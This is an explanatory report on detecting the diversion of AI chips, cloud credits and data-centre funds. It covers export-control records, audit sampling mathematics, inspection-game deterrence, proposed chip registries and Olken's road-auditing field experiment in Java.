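# Detecting the diversion of chips, cloud credits and data-centre funds in AI supply chains

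## What can be diverted, and which records would show it

Developers of artificial intelligence train and run their largest models on specialised chips, most of which come from the US company Nvidia. Manufacturers mount the chips in servers, and operators install thousands of these servers in data centres, buildings equipped with heavy power supplies and cooling. A developer without a data centre can rent computing time from a cloud provider. The equipment is expensive. The 74 servers at issue in a Taiwanese criminal case of August 2026 held nearly US$40 million of computing power, or more than half a million dollars per server, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*. Some sales are also illegal without a government licence, particularly sales to China, which the United States has restricted since October 2022.

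Diversion means moving goods, computing capacity or money away from their declared recipient, place or purpose. Misappropriation is diversion by someone the owner entrusted with the asset, such as a developer, a contractor or an employee. The distinction determines who will complain. A reseller that buys servers with its own money, declares them for Malaysia and then sends them to China has not stolen anything. The designer, the server builder and the distributor have all been paid, so only the government whose rule the sale broke has a grievance. When a contractor bills a developer for cable it never delivered, the developer has lost money and can check its books for evidence.

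Chips and servers are physical goods with serial numbers, and they keep their resale value. A cloud credit is a prepaid or donated right to use a cloud provider's computers up to a stated value. The holder can spend it on work the donor never agreed to, or let a stranger use the account. Data-centre money (loans, grants, investors' capital) pays for land, concrete, transformers and labour. It has no serial number, so tracing it requires checking what the site received in exchange. Computing capacity can also be diverted while the hardware stays where it should be. In the reading of Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, now treats remote access to controlled computing power as a route of diversion comparable to shipping the chips.

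Export diversion has left far more public evidence than the theft of construction funds or cloud credits. The US Justice Department has brought about half a dozen smuggling cases against Nvidia's customers, and Epoch AI, a research institute, has built a database of public allegations from 2024 and 2025. No one appears to have published a comparable tally for stolen credits or data-centre money. This is surely partly because exports cross borders, so exporters must submit filings that a dedicated agency reads, while a company that loses credits or overpays a builder can write off the loss without telling anyone. The lack of public evidence of theft is therefore a poor reason to think that funds and credits are safe.

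### One server, from designer to data hall

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe several ways customers buy AI servers. Some buy directly from a chip designer such as Nvidia, some from a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, and others through distributors and resellers. There are only a few large distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, and they rarely sell to end customers. They supply resellers, which are smaller firms scattered around the world.

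A server can take a long route to a data hall in Malaysia, from designer to builder to distributor to reseller. The operator of the hall sends the reseller a purchase order. It may also have to sign an end-use statement; Nvidia, for example, requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they will use them. The reseller then places its own order with the distributor, and the distributor with the builder, so the order the builder receives may not name the operator. Invoices follow the same chain in reverse, from the builder to the operator.

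If the server leaves from the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder must first file an electronic declaration, the Electronic Export Information, which names the goods, the parties and the destination. This is the closest thing to an official record of the sale, but it doesn't cover every shipment, and the filer may know little about the ones it does cover. A server that a factory in Taiwan ships straight to Malaysia needs no US filing, even where US law still controls the goods. Mondaq's *Census Bureau Releases Final Rule Clarifying Filing Requirements For In-Transit Shipments* (2025) notes that goods merely passing through the United States in transit need none either. Under the same 2025 rule, a warehouse operator or customs broker can be responsible for the filing, working from information others have supplied. Jones Walker's *Warehouses, Brokers, And FTZs* (2025) adds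 that the "ultimate consignee" entry reflects what the filer knows at the time of export, so the declaration records only where the filer believes the server will go.

The carrier then issues an air waybill, or a bill of lading if the goods go by sea, and its tracking system logs each movement of the package. A warehouse near the destination counts the crates and writes a receiving report. Finally, the operator installs the server in a rack, and a well-run operator also enters the serial number in an inventory.

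| Record | Who makes it | Who else sees it | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | The buyer at each sale | That buyer's supplier | A buyer ordering through a front company |
| End-use statement | The end customer | The exporter; BIS, if the sale needs a licence | The end customer |
| Commercial invoice | The seller at each sale | The buyer, the carrier, customs officers | The seller, alone or with the buyer |
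| Export filing | The exporter or its forwarder | BIS, the Census Bureau, US customs | The exporter, or anyone who feeds it false details |
| Air waybill or bill of lading | The carrier or forwarder, from the shipper's description | Shipper, consignee, customs officers | The shipper |
| Tracking data | The carrier's own system | Shipper and consignee | Few people outside the carrier |
| Warehouse receiving report | Warehouse staff | The warehouse's client | The warehouse, alone or with its client |
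| Serial-number inventory | The data-centre operator | Often nobody | The operator |
| Payment record | The banks | Payer and payee | Hard to alter, though the payer may be a front |

Together these documents make up the chain of custody, the record of who held an item at each step from factory to final site. In most rows the party with a motive to lie either writes the record or supplies the information in it. The carrier and the bank are the main outsiders, and neither has looked inside the box, so tracking data can be accurate even when the goods are mislabelled. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) describes a smuggling network, announced by US authorities in December 2025, whose workers allegedly relabelled AI chips under an invented brand and shipped them as "adapters".

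The law also keeps export filings confidential, so neither a server builder nor a private auditor can look up what a reseller declared. BIS can see the filings, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that these add up shipments over time and do not show what is in a given building today. To reconcile the two, an investigator needs a material balance, which is opening stock plus receipts, minus removals and the closing count. Anything left over is unaccounted for. The filings supply some of the receipts, but the closing count has to come from the data hall. The general US record-keeping rules for exports require companies to keep records for at least five years, according to Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* (2026), but those records do not include inventory logs.

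### The three-way match

The standard business defence against false paperwork is the three-way match. A company pays a supplier's invoice only if it agrees with the purchase order and the receiving record. Suppose a data-centre operator orders 64 servers and is invoiced for 64, but staff at the loading dock count only 60. The accounts department withholds payment for the other four and asks about the discrepancy. The match also catches invoices for goods nobody ordered and prices higher than those on the purchase order.

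All of this depends on different people making the three records. Suppose a dishonest manager has a one-in-five chance of persuading any given clerk to sign a false record. If one clerk keeps both the receiving log and the invoice file, the chance of a successful fraud is still one in five. If two clerks with different bosses keep them, the chance of persuading both is one in twenty-five, provided they decide independently. A third document adds no protection if it comes from a clerk who already keeps one of the others. Comparing two independent records of the same thing is called reconciliation, and most of its value comes from their independence.

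The three-way match has a more basic limit in detecting export diversion, because it protects whoever is paying, which in this case is the smuggler's front company. If the company orders 64 servers, is invoiced for 64 and receives 64 at a warehouse in Malaysia, all three documents are accurate and agree. The diversion starts after the match is complete, when the servers leave the warehouse.

The version that Avellar and Grunewald propose for exports therefore follows chips further down the supply chain. An auditor would draw a random sample of chips and compare the licence application with the carrier's tracking data, the waybill, and the recipient's receiving reports and inventory logs. BIS already has the authority to do this, but Avellar and Grunewald say it is unclear how systematically the agency does so. They expect document checks alone to work only against smugglers of low to moderate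 sophistication, since documents can be forged.

Payments deserve more attention than they usually get, because the bank that records a transfer does not help write the shipping papers. Morrison Foerster lists any payment from a company not named on those papers as a warning sign, and US prosecutors allege this pattern in a 2025 case against a California exporter. Serial numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. A 2026 US indictment alleges that men affiliated with Super Micro had serial-number stickers put on non-working replica servers for inspectors to find.

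Construction payments leave a similar set of records. The builder of a data centre typically applies for payment each month, listing every part of the job and the share of it now complete. The application is backed by subcontractors' invoices, delivery tickets for steel and concrete, and time sheets. An architect or an inspector visits and certifies the progress, and the lender releases the next instalment. The builder can overstate how much work it has done, and a friendly supplier can write tickets for loads that never came. The developer can also take an instalment that was properly claimed and spend it on another project. The builder's papers would then be in order, and only the developer's bank account would show the diversion. The inspector is supposed to be independent, but that depends a good deal on who chose the inspector and who pays the fee. Some checks also have to be made during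 construction, since nobody can count the reinforcing bars once the concrete has set.

With a cloud credit, by contrast, the provider records the award, the running balance and every hour of use by account and machine type, so the user has little chance to falsify the log. Any lie is usually in the application, which may describe an invented start-up or research project. The log will show that an account used a thousand hours of computing, but someone has to look at the work itself to tell whether it served the declared purpose. The log also identifies the account more reliably than the person using it. Morrison Foerster advises operators to keep logs of who used their machines, when and from where, partly because investigators may later need them.

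The three-way match of purchase order, receiving record and invoice is also weaker for cloud services, because nothing is physically delivered and the provider's meter produces both the invoice and the only receiving record. A customer that wants to check the bill, or to catch an employee running private jobs, has to keep its own log of the work it submitted.

### What US export law asks of a seller

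BIS controls exports from the United States, re-exports between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that until November 2026, advanced AI chips and the computers containing them needed a licence for about 40 countries. They also needed one anywhere in the world if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, was headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That second requirement dates from November 2023. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it still applies when the recipient is in Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates.

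So the legality of a shipment can depend on who owns the company at the delivery address. An air waybill has a space for the consignee's address but not for its parent company, which is why sellers have to run a know-your-customer check, which looks into who a buyer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS maintains the headquarters requirement has always covered sales on behalf of such a company, including those in which it was the indirect purchaser. Even if the consignee and its owners have clean records, the requirement may still cover the sale if someone else paid.

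How far a seller must investigate depends on what the law counts as "knowledge". Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the goods on, unless they know that the reseller means to divert them. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes. A "red flag", such as an order that does not fit the buyer's stated needs, creates a duty to ask. Without such a duty, sellers could reduce their liability by asking fewer questions. BIS guidance therefore forbids firms to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they will do with the product.

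Even so, liability weakens with each resale. The builder knows the distributor, the distributor knows the reseller, and perhaps only the reseller has met the customer. Foreign resellers are liable too, because US law still applies to the goods abroad. BIS can fine a reseller in Kuala Lumpur on its own authority, but a criminal case needs an indictment and then an extradition, and reading the reseller's books may need the Malaysian government's help. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a US non-profit that investigates illicit networks, describes a stronger duty for exporters, to trace end users down the supply chain, and still finds gaps in enforcement. It asks for stronger and more consistent verification requirements for intermediaries. Both accounts place the weakness among the resellers, which are the most numerous firms and the hardest for US officials to reach.

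In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied the licence requirement to that stretch. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which binds while the agency collects comments. It took effect on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. Besides limiting remote access to computing, the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within any of the five, because BIS considers that these countries present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. A Malaysian reseller that sells a server to another Malaysian-owned firm therefore now generally needs a US licence, even if the buyer has no Chinese parent.

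BIS decides applications case by case. According to the National Law Review (2026), it weighs national security, how good the country's own export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that goods already on their way when the rule appeared could continue under the old terms if they arrived within 30 days. Holland & Knight's account of 1 December lists the same five countries and describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which exempts transactions involving only certain preapproved entities.

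Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, provided the exporter files monthly reports. The exemption relies heavily on the American company being what it appears to be, and prosecutors allege that a Florida front company made the purchases in one 2025 case. Each report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the product, its computing power, the quantity and the date. This gives BIS a regular record of ownership, which the shipping papers lack. The reports need not include serial numbers, so an inspector could use one to check how many servers a hall should contain, but not whether they are the ones the exporter sold. The same rule abolished a special authorisation for foreign data centres, the Data Center Validated End User programme, whose members had to keep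 inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year.

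## Theory: what counting, sampling and the threat of audit can detect

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries which promised not to build nuclear weapons are not diverting uranium or plutonium from civilian plants. It cannot measure every container, and the plants write their own records. Statisticians gave the agency rules for checking whether a plant's records balance and for choosing which containers to open. Game theorists studied when the risk of inspection deters a party that would otherwise cheat. Most of this work also applies to servers and building materials, though servers are easier to count and move than plutonium.

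### Balancing the books

The material balance works because goods that enter a building must either still be there or have left. IAEA (1982), in its *Safeguards Technical Manual*, writes it as an equation:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − removals − closing count

Suppose a data centre starts the year with 1,000 servers, receives 400 and retires 50. It should end the year with 1,350. If a count finds 1,320, then 30 are missing.

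A gap can have causes other than theft. According to the manual, unmeasured stock, processing losses and clerical mistakes all add to the figure, as does diversion. The 30 servers could be in a repair shop, or someone may have scrapped them without filling in the form. But the investigator can use serial numbers to identify which 30 are missing and ask what happened to each one. Serial numbers also leave almost no room for measurement error, because a recount will usually correct a miscount.

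The equation works only if all four figures come from observation. The manual warns against figures calculated "by difference", such as when a plant doesn't measure a waste stream but records it as what went in minus what came out. The balance is then always zero, however much has gone missing. A data centre would make the same mistake if it listed every server it couldn't find in the annual count as "retired".

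With bulk goods the measurements themselves are uncertain. Suppose delivery tickets show that a builder received 10,000 cubic metres of concrete, and a surveyor estimates how much is actually in the foundations. The estimate has a standard error of 200 cubic metres, meaning that errors of about that size are typical. Even if the builder is honest, the survey will show some shortfall about half the time. Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, set out the usual statistical test for this situation, which works as follows here:

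1. The auditor decides how often she is willing to accuse an honest builder, say 5% of the time. With normally distributed errors, this means raising the alarm only if the measured shortfall exceeds 1.645 standard errors, or 329 cubic metres.
2. If the builder really did divert some concrete, the measured shortfall scatters around the true loss. When the true loss is exactly 329 cubic metres, half the measurements fall below the alarm level, so the auditor catches the builder only half the time.
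3. To be caught 95% of the time, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors above the alarm level. That makes 3.29 standard errors, or about 660 cubic metres.

A builder could divert 200 cubic metres, 2% of the pour, and face only a 26% chance of an alarm. The auditor could lower the alarm level, but she would then accuse honest builders more often. Halving the measurement error is better, since it cuts the smallest diversion she can reliably detect from 660 cubic metres to 330 without adding false alarms.

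Nuclear plants have this problem even with very good instruments. In one of the manual's examples, a plant receives 40 batches of about 10 kg of plutonium each, and the standard error of the balance is 2.6 kg. By the same rule, the plant would reliably notice only a loss of about 8.5 kg or more. Another example in the manual uses 8 kg as the amount an inspection must be able to detect.

Most of the uncertainty in the plutonium balance comes from errors that repeat in every batch, such as those from a miscalibrated scale. A repeated error of 0.044 kg per batch grows to 1.76 kg over 40 batches. A random error of 0.109 kg per batch grows to only 0.69 kg, because random errors partly cancel. For an auditor of building materials, calibrating the weighbridge therefore matters more than weighing each truck twice.

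A thief can also spread the loss over time. Suppose the builder diverts 200 cubic metres from each of four pours, and the surveyor's errors are independent. If the auditor tests each pour separately and keeps her overall false-alarm rate at 5%, she has about a 37% chance of catching him. If she adds the four shortfalls together, she is testing a loss of 800 against a standard error of 400, and her chance rises to about 64%. Avenhaus and Zamir prove this more generally for a plant that takes stock at regular intervals. If the speed of detection does not matter, the inspector's best test against a diverter who chooses the schedule that is worst for her is to add up all the balances. But she has to wait until the end, when the material may be long gone.

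The balance also measures only quantity, so it cannot show whether the holder of a cloud credit spent it on the declared purpose.

### Random samples

If a thief takes servers without altering the records, the inspector's count will be lower than the recorded total. The thief can hide the theft from a count, for instance by replacing each stolen server with a non-working dummy. The count then matches the records, so the inspector has to examine individual machines.

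Suppose a hall has 2,000 servers, of which 100 are fake. An inspector picks one at random, and the chance that it is real is 1,900 in 2,000. If it is, the chance that the next one is also real is 1,899 in 1,999. Multiplying these fractions for each server picked gives the chance of finding no fakes, which falls just below 5% after 58 servers. A random sample of 58 therefore finds at least one fake with 95% probability, provided the test always recognises a fake.

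The IAEA manual gives a shortcut. If N is the number of items, d the number of fakes and β the acceptable chance of missing them all, the sample size is approximately

n = ½ × (1 − β^(1/d)) × (2N − d + 1)

With N = 2,000, d = 100 and β = 0.05, this gives 58 after rounding up. A simpler formula in the manual, N × (1 − β^(1/d)), gives 60, and a difference of two servers hardly matters for a data hall. Krieger and Burr compare the agency's approximation with the exact calculation in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing*.

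The number of fakes matters far more.

| Fakes among 2,000 servers | Servers to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 58 |
| 20 | 277 |
| 10 | 517 |
| 1 | 1,900 |

The size of the hall makes little difference to the number of checks needed if the proportion of fakes stays the same. With 1,000 fakes among 20,000 servers, the inspector needs to check 59. Sampling can therefore detect large-scale substitution with few checks, but finding a few missing machines takes many more. At more than half a million dollars per server, ten fakes could hide the loss of over $5 million of equipment, and the inspector would have to examine a quarter of the hall to have a good chance of finding one.

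The IAEA calculates d by dividing the amount it wants to be able to detect by the amount in each item, because it assumes that a diverter will falsify as few items as possible and so empty each one completely. In one example, a plant holds 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium each, and the agency wants to detect a loss of 1,500 kg. The diverter must empty 75 containers, and the simpler formula gives a sample of 470. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017) note in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* that such plans treat every item in a group as holding the same amount. A hall that mixes old and new servers breaks this assumption, and a thief would presumably take the newest, so the inspector should sample each model separately.

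The diverter gains little by spreading his fakes across several groups or buildings if the inspector takes from each one the sample she would need if the whole loss were there. The manual gives three examples in which the 1,500 kg is divided differently among seven groups of containers. The chance of missing the fakes in a given group is often high, but the chance of missing them in all seven stays between 4.3% and 4.9%.

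All these figures assume a perfect test. If the inspector's test detects only one fake in ten, each server she picks has a 0.5% chance of exposing the fraud (5% of servers are fake, and she notices a tenth of those). Checking 58 servers gives her about a 25% chance, and she would need to check about 590 to get back to 95%. With only ten fakes in the hall, the same test would miss all of them about a third of the time even if she examined every machine. If she only reads labels, and someone has copied those labels onto the replicas, her chance is zero at any sample size. Spending on a better test, such as switching the server on and making it do some work, will often improve detection more than spending on a larger sample.

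*Attributes Sampling* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) distinguishes attributes sampling from variables sampling. Attributes sampling looks for differences of kind, such as between a real server and a replica, and the paper treats its false-alarm rate as zero. Variables sampling compares quantities, such as the reported and measured thickness of a slab, so inspectors who use it can accuse an honest party by mistake. IAEA inspectors use both. For a quick test, they might tip a container to see whether it weighs about the right amount. This catches an empty container but may miss one that is still more than half full, so they also measure some items accurately.

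### When the threat of audit is enough

An audit can also prevent diversion that it would never have found. For a would-be diverter who cares only about money, crime does not pay if

chance of audit × chance that the audit yields usable proof × penalty > gain

Suppose a diversion would bring in $10 million and the penalty is $40 million. To deter it, the probability of an audit multiplied by the probability that the audit produces usable proof must exceed 25%. If every site gets an audit, each audit needs more than a 25% chance of producing proof. If only half of the sites get one, that chance must exceed 50%. If fewer than a quarter do, audits cannot deter the diversion even if they would always produce proof. The one-in-ten test with its sample of 58 only just reaches the threshold, and only if every hall gets an audit and every discovery leads to the full penalty.

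Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the same condition from ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger is indifferent between buying a ticket and riding without one when the chance of a check times the fine equals the fare. Avenhaus also models arms-control treaties, assuming that a violator who is caught both loses the gain and pays the penalty. With the same gain of 10 and penalty of 40, the chance of detection needed for deterrence falls from 25% to 20% (10/(10 + 40)). Confiscating the servers or the profits therefore adds to deterrence even if the fine stays the same.

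False alarms weaken deterrence because they impose costs on honest firms. If an honest firm has a 5% chance of a false accusation that would cost it $4 million, the deterrence threshold in the treaty model rises only from 20% to 20.4%. If the chance is 25% and the cost is $10 million, the threshold rises from 20% to 25%.

BIS makes about 1,500 end-use checks a year against millions of controlled items exported, according to IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. If one shipment in a thousand were checked, and every check of a diverted shipment produced proof, the penalty needed to deter a $10 million diversion would have to exceed $10 billion. A front company with no money could not pay even a $40 million fine, so a larger one would not deter it further, though its owners might well fear prison. An agency with few inspectors has to concentrate them where diversion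 is most profitable, as Avenhaus also recommends on the basis of the arms-control models.

Deterrence also depends on whether the inspector will keep inspecting once everyone complies. In Avenhaus's ticket model she would not, because checking honest passengers costs money and brings in no fines. Some passengers therefore always travel without a ticket, and their share equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. The treaty model has a similar problem if false alarms are possible, because checking a compliant state can then only embarrass both sides. The inspector can solve this by announcing a policy in advance and binding herself to it. In the treaty model, a credible announcement brings the state into full compliance. A regulator that publishes its audit rate and has a budget it can spend only on audits is in a better position than one that decides case by case.

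Inspectors also have to be hard to predict. Avenhaus reports that actual fares, fines and checks in Munich roughly matched the model, yet the city treasurer complained in 1997 that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus offers the possible explanation that habitual fare-dodgers recognised the inspectors before they could begin checking.

### Where the assumptions fail

An inspector's observation has to be independent of the record she is checking, as in the three-way match. The IAEA measures each sampled item itself and compares the result with the operator's figure. A data-centre auditor who copies the closing count from the operator's inventory log has no independent figure to compare with the log.

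The deterrence condition also assumes honest auditors. If half of all sites are audited and 60% of audits yield proof, a diverter faces a 30% chance of punishment, which is enough to deter him in the example above. But if a third of the auditors would take a bribe, the chance falls to 20%, which is too low. A larger sample would not help, because the corrupt auditor has already found the fraud. A field experiment on Indonesian village roads tested how much auditing achieves where officials are known to take bribes.

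Items missing from the list of what should exist are harder to deal with, because a random sample can include only items on the list. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Much of the remaining 4.5 million is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. An inspector could check every chip on a list of the other 19 million, find them all in place, and learn nothing about that million. *How to Catch a GPU* uses the million as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and recommends whistleblower programmes alongside inspection.

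*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also treats undeclared chips as a significant challenge. Under its scheme, governments could require owners to report every cluster of more than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip released in 2022), compare the reports with distributors' sales records, and interview technicians who know how to build data centres. It predicts that the largest sites, with the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s, will be hard to hide, but says that consolidating chips gets harder as the permitted quantity shrinks.

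Goods can also move between counts. If inspectors visit one hall on Monday and another on Thursday, the same servers could appear in both totals. Counting both halls on the same day avoids this, as does comparing serial numbers, provided nobody has altered or swapped them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends visits at short notice and at random times. In the tampering inspections it proposes, inspectors choose chips at random by their identifiers and the operator has to produce them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors count the chips once and then install security cameras to check that none leave. For newer chips, they suggest attestation, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity with a built-in secret key, together with measuring how long the chip takes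 to reply to servers at known locations. If someone extracts the key, another device can answer from a false location.

How often an inspector should count depends on how quickly a diversion pays off. Avenhaus models a facility where a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to reveal any violation, and where the violator gains more the longer he goes undetected. If the penalty exceeds the gain from a full year, the final inspection is enough to deter him, and earlier visits only add false alarms. Otherwise the inspector needs interim visits. Newer chips overtake older ones within a few years, so a buyer who has diverted chips for even one year gets much of their value. A penalty that is large relative to the purchase price may therefore still be too small for the final inspection alone to deter him.

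*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) examines the related problem of catching a forbidden training run by inspecting random chips at regular intervals. A developer could use fewer chips for longer, so that each inspection is less likely to pick one of them, but each chip would then face more inspections, and the developer's chance of escaping detection would rise by less than 5%. This result applies only if inspectors can reach the chips throughout the run, which is not the case for smuggled chips.

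### Chip registries with random audits

Several authors propose a registry of advanced AI chips to supply the missing list. Later authors trace the idea to several papers, including CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). ChinaTalk's *How to Enforce the Chip Ban* describes a simple version in which the manufacturer gives each chip a unique identifier and sellers register each sale with BIS. They must also report second-hand sales and any chips lost or destroyed. BIS then picks chips at random and checks that the registered owner has them. It has used such checks for larger equipment, such as the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon.

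Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks a registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, its manufacturer TSMC, and four large buyers (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). A later phase would add a chain of custody, under which the last recorded holder of a diverted chip is responsible for it. That would give each reseller a reason to investigate its customer and record the sale promptly. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide registry with supply-chain audits that resemble tax audits, as part of a system for halting dangerous AI training.

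A registry would provide the first three figures in the material balance, and the random audits would stand in for the closing count. Factory output is probably the most reliable of these figures, because so few factories make the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts fewer than two dozen plants able to make chips of the relevant generations in 2023, and rates a registry as feasible in the near term. Removals are less reliable, because an owner who has sold a chip illegally can report it as destroyed. Under ChinaTalk's scheme, the chip would then drop out of the pool from which BIS draws its sample. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists verifying that obsolete chips have been decommissioned among the hard problems of tracking chips.

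Resale also makes chips hard to trace. Avellar and Grunewald limit their document checks to a random sample because following every chip would involve too many countries and intermediaries. Sampling reduces the work, but it doesn't make it easier to trace a sampled chip that has passed through several resellers.

Belfield argues that auditors need not check every chip or seller. A data centre able to train a leading model needs so many chips that random audits "would probably be enough to catch evidence of diversion". The sampling formula supports him for large diversions. If 10,000 chips are missing from a registry of one million, a random sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 1,000 are missing, the sample has to be about 3,000 for the same chance. A smuggler who supplies a few dozen servers to a university would most likely escape detection.

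Even the sample of 300 costs more to check than it seems, because the chips could be in 300 different buildings. To save on travel, an auditor would choose some buildings and check many chips in each. But a dishonest operator is likely to have diverted many chips from one site, and honest operators none, so the chance of detection depends mainly on how many sites the auditor visits. Suppose that chips have been diverted from 5 of 100 data halls. Visiting 20 halls gives a 68% chance of reaching at least one of the five, however many servers the auditor examines in each. A 95% chance requires visiting 45.

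Avellar and Grunewald suggest reducing the number of visits by layering the checks. Remote location tests would cover many chips cheaply, and an odd result would trigger a video or on-site inspection. This works only for chips that are switched on and can respond to the test, so it leaves shipping and warehousing largely uncovered. Some visits also have to remain random, because if inspectors went only where the remote test raised an alarm, anyone who could defeat that test would never be inspected.

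## A field experiment that dug up roads to find missing materials

The deterrence calculations above assume that the chance of proof and the size of the penalty are known. On a real building project nobody knows either, and the auditors may take bribes. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken measured what auditing achieves under these conditions. He worked with 608 villages in East and Central Java that were each about to build a road. He arranged for government auditors to visit a random selection of them, then sent engineers to dig into the finished roads and work out how much material they contained.

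### The villages and the two lotteries

The Kecamatan (subdistrict) Development Project, an Indonesian government programme funded by a World Bank loan, paid for the roads. A typical village received about $8,800, more than its usual annual budget. An elected committee of villagers bought the materials, hired the workers and built the road without a contractor. The standard design has a base of sand, a layer of rocks 10 to 15 cm across, and gravel on top.

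A dishonest committee could ask a supplier to write a receipt for more rock than he had delivered, or for a higher price than he had charged, and share the difference with him. Javanese villagers often work on public projects for free, so a committee could also bill the project for their wages and keep the money.

The programme already had some safeguards. It paid the grant in three instalments, and the committee had to account for its spending at an open village meeting before it could collect the second and third. Only 30 to 50 of about 2,500 adults came, mostly from the village elite. The national audit agency, BPKP, also audited about 4% of projects.

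Olken raised the chance of an audit to 100% in 283 villages and left it at 4% in the other 325. He drew lots by subdistrict, so all the study villages in a subdistrict were in the same group. Otherwise, a village head who heard that auditors were coming next door might have expected them too, and behaved better without being in the audit group. The villages learned of the audits after the programme had fixed their budgets but before they had bought any materials, so the news could not affect the choice of project or the planned cost.

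To show that the threat of an audit was real, BPKP audited one village in each of the chosen subdistricts during construction. It audited all 283 villages once the roads were finished, and its auditors presented their findings at public village meetings. The engineers dug between May and August 2004, before the final audits in September. Most villages in the audit group had therefore not yet seen an auditor when the engineers arrived. Nobody had told the villagers about the engineering survey, so no committee could prepare for it.

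A second lottery, village by village, tested whether ordinary villagers could do the auditors' job. In a third of the villages, Olken's team sent 300 or 500 written invitations to each accountability meeting. In another third, the invitations came with an anonymous comment form. This lottery was independent of the audit lottery, so each kind of monitoring occurred both with and without the other.

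### How to measure a finished road

Each committee had to file a final report listing the quantity and price of every material and every type of labour, and the total had to equal the grant. Any stolen money therefore had to be reported as spending on something the road never received. Olken's team independently estimated the road's cost and compared the estimate with the report line by line.

To estimate quantities, an engineer and an assistant dug ten core samples, each 40 cm by 40 cm, at random points on each road and measured the volumes of sand, rock and gravel in them. They then multiplied the average volume per square metre by the road's area. The ten holes cover only 1.6 square metres, or about one two-thousandth of a road 1 km long and 3 m wide. But because the points were random, a builder who didn't know them in advance couldn't put extra rock only there.

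Surveyors collected three to five price quotes for each material, including delivery to the village, and Olken used the median. They asked suppliers, truck drivers, quarry workers and recent buyers, all from outside the village, and did not mention the road programme until the end of the interview. Of the people interviewed, 27% had supplied the programme, but leaving out their answers did not change the results.

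Labour can't be dug up and measured as materials can, so the surveyors held five interviews with workers in each village and asked which tasks had been paid, at what daily wage and for how many hours. Olken combined the answers with the engineers' measurements of the work and an estimate of how much a person can do in a day. This part of the measurement relies most on assumptions.

Some material also goes missing without being stolen. Sand blows off trucks, and engineers never scoop every bit of gravel out of a hole. To measure these losses, Olken built four 60-metre test roads in different parts of Java. His team measured all the materials in the delivery trucks. Between a week and a year after each road was finished, several engineers measured it again with the core-sampling method. They recovered all of the sand, but only one cubic metre of rock for every 1.2 delivered and one of gravel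 for every 1.75. Some of the gravel had probably slipped between the rocks and been counted as sand.

Missing expenditures are then

missing expenditures = log(reported cost) − log(actual cost)

where the actual cost is the independent estimate after correction for normal losses. Suppose a committee reports 100 cubic metres of rock and the engineers measure 72. If they normally recover 90% of what goes into a road, this one used 72 ÷ 0.9 = 80 cubic metres, so 20% of the reported rock is missing. Without the correction, they would have accused the committee of stealing 28%.

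With equal prices on both sides, the logarithmic measure in this example is log(100/80), or about 0.22. Olken treats such figures as percentages, which is accurate for small gaps but slightly overstates larger ones. A figure of 27.7% in a single village would mean that about 24% of its reported spending was missing.

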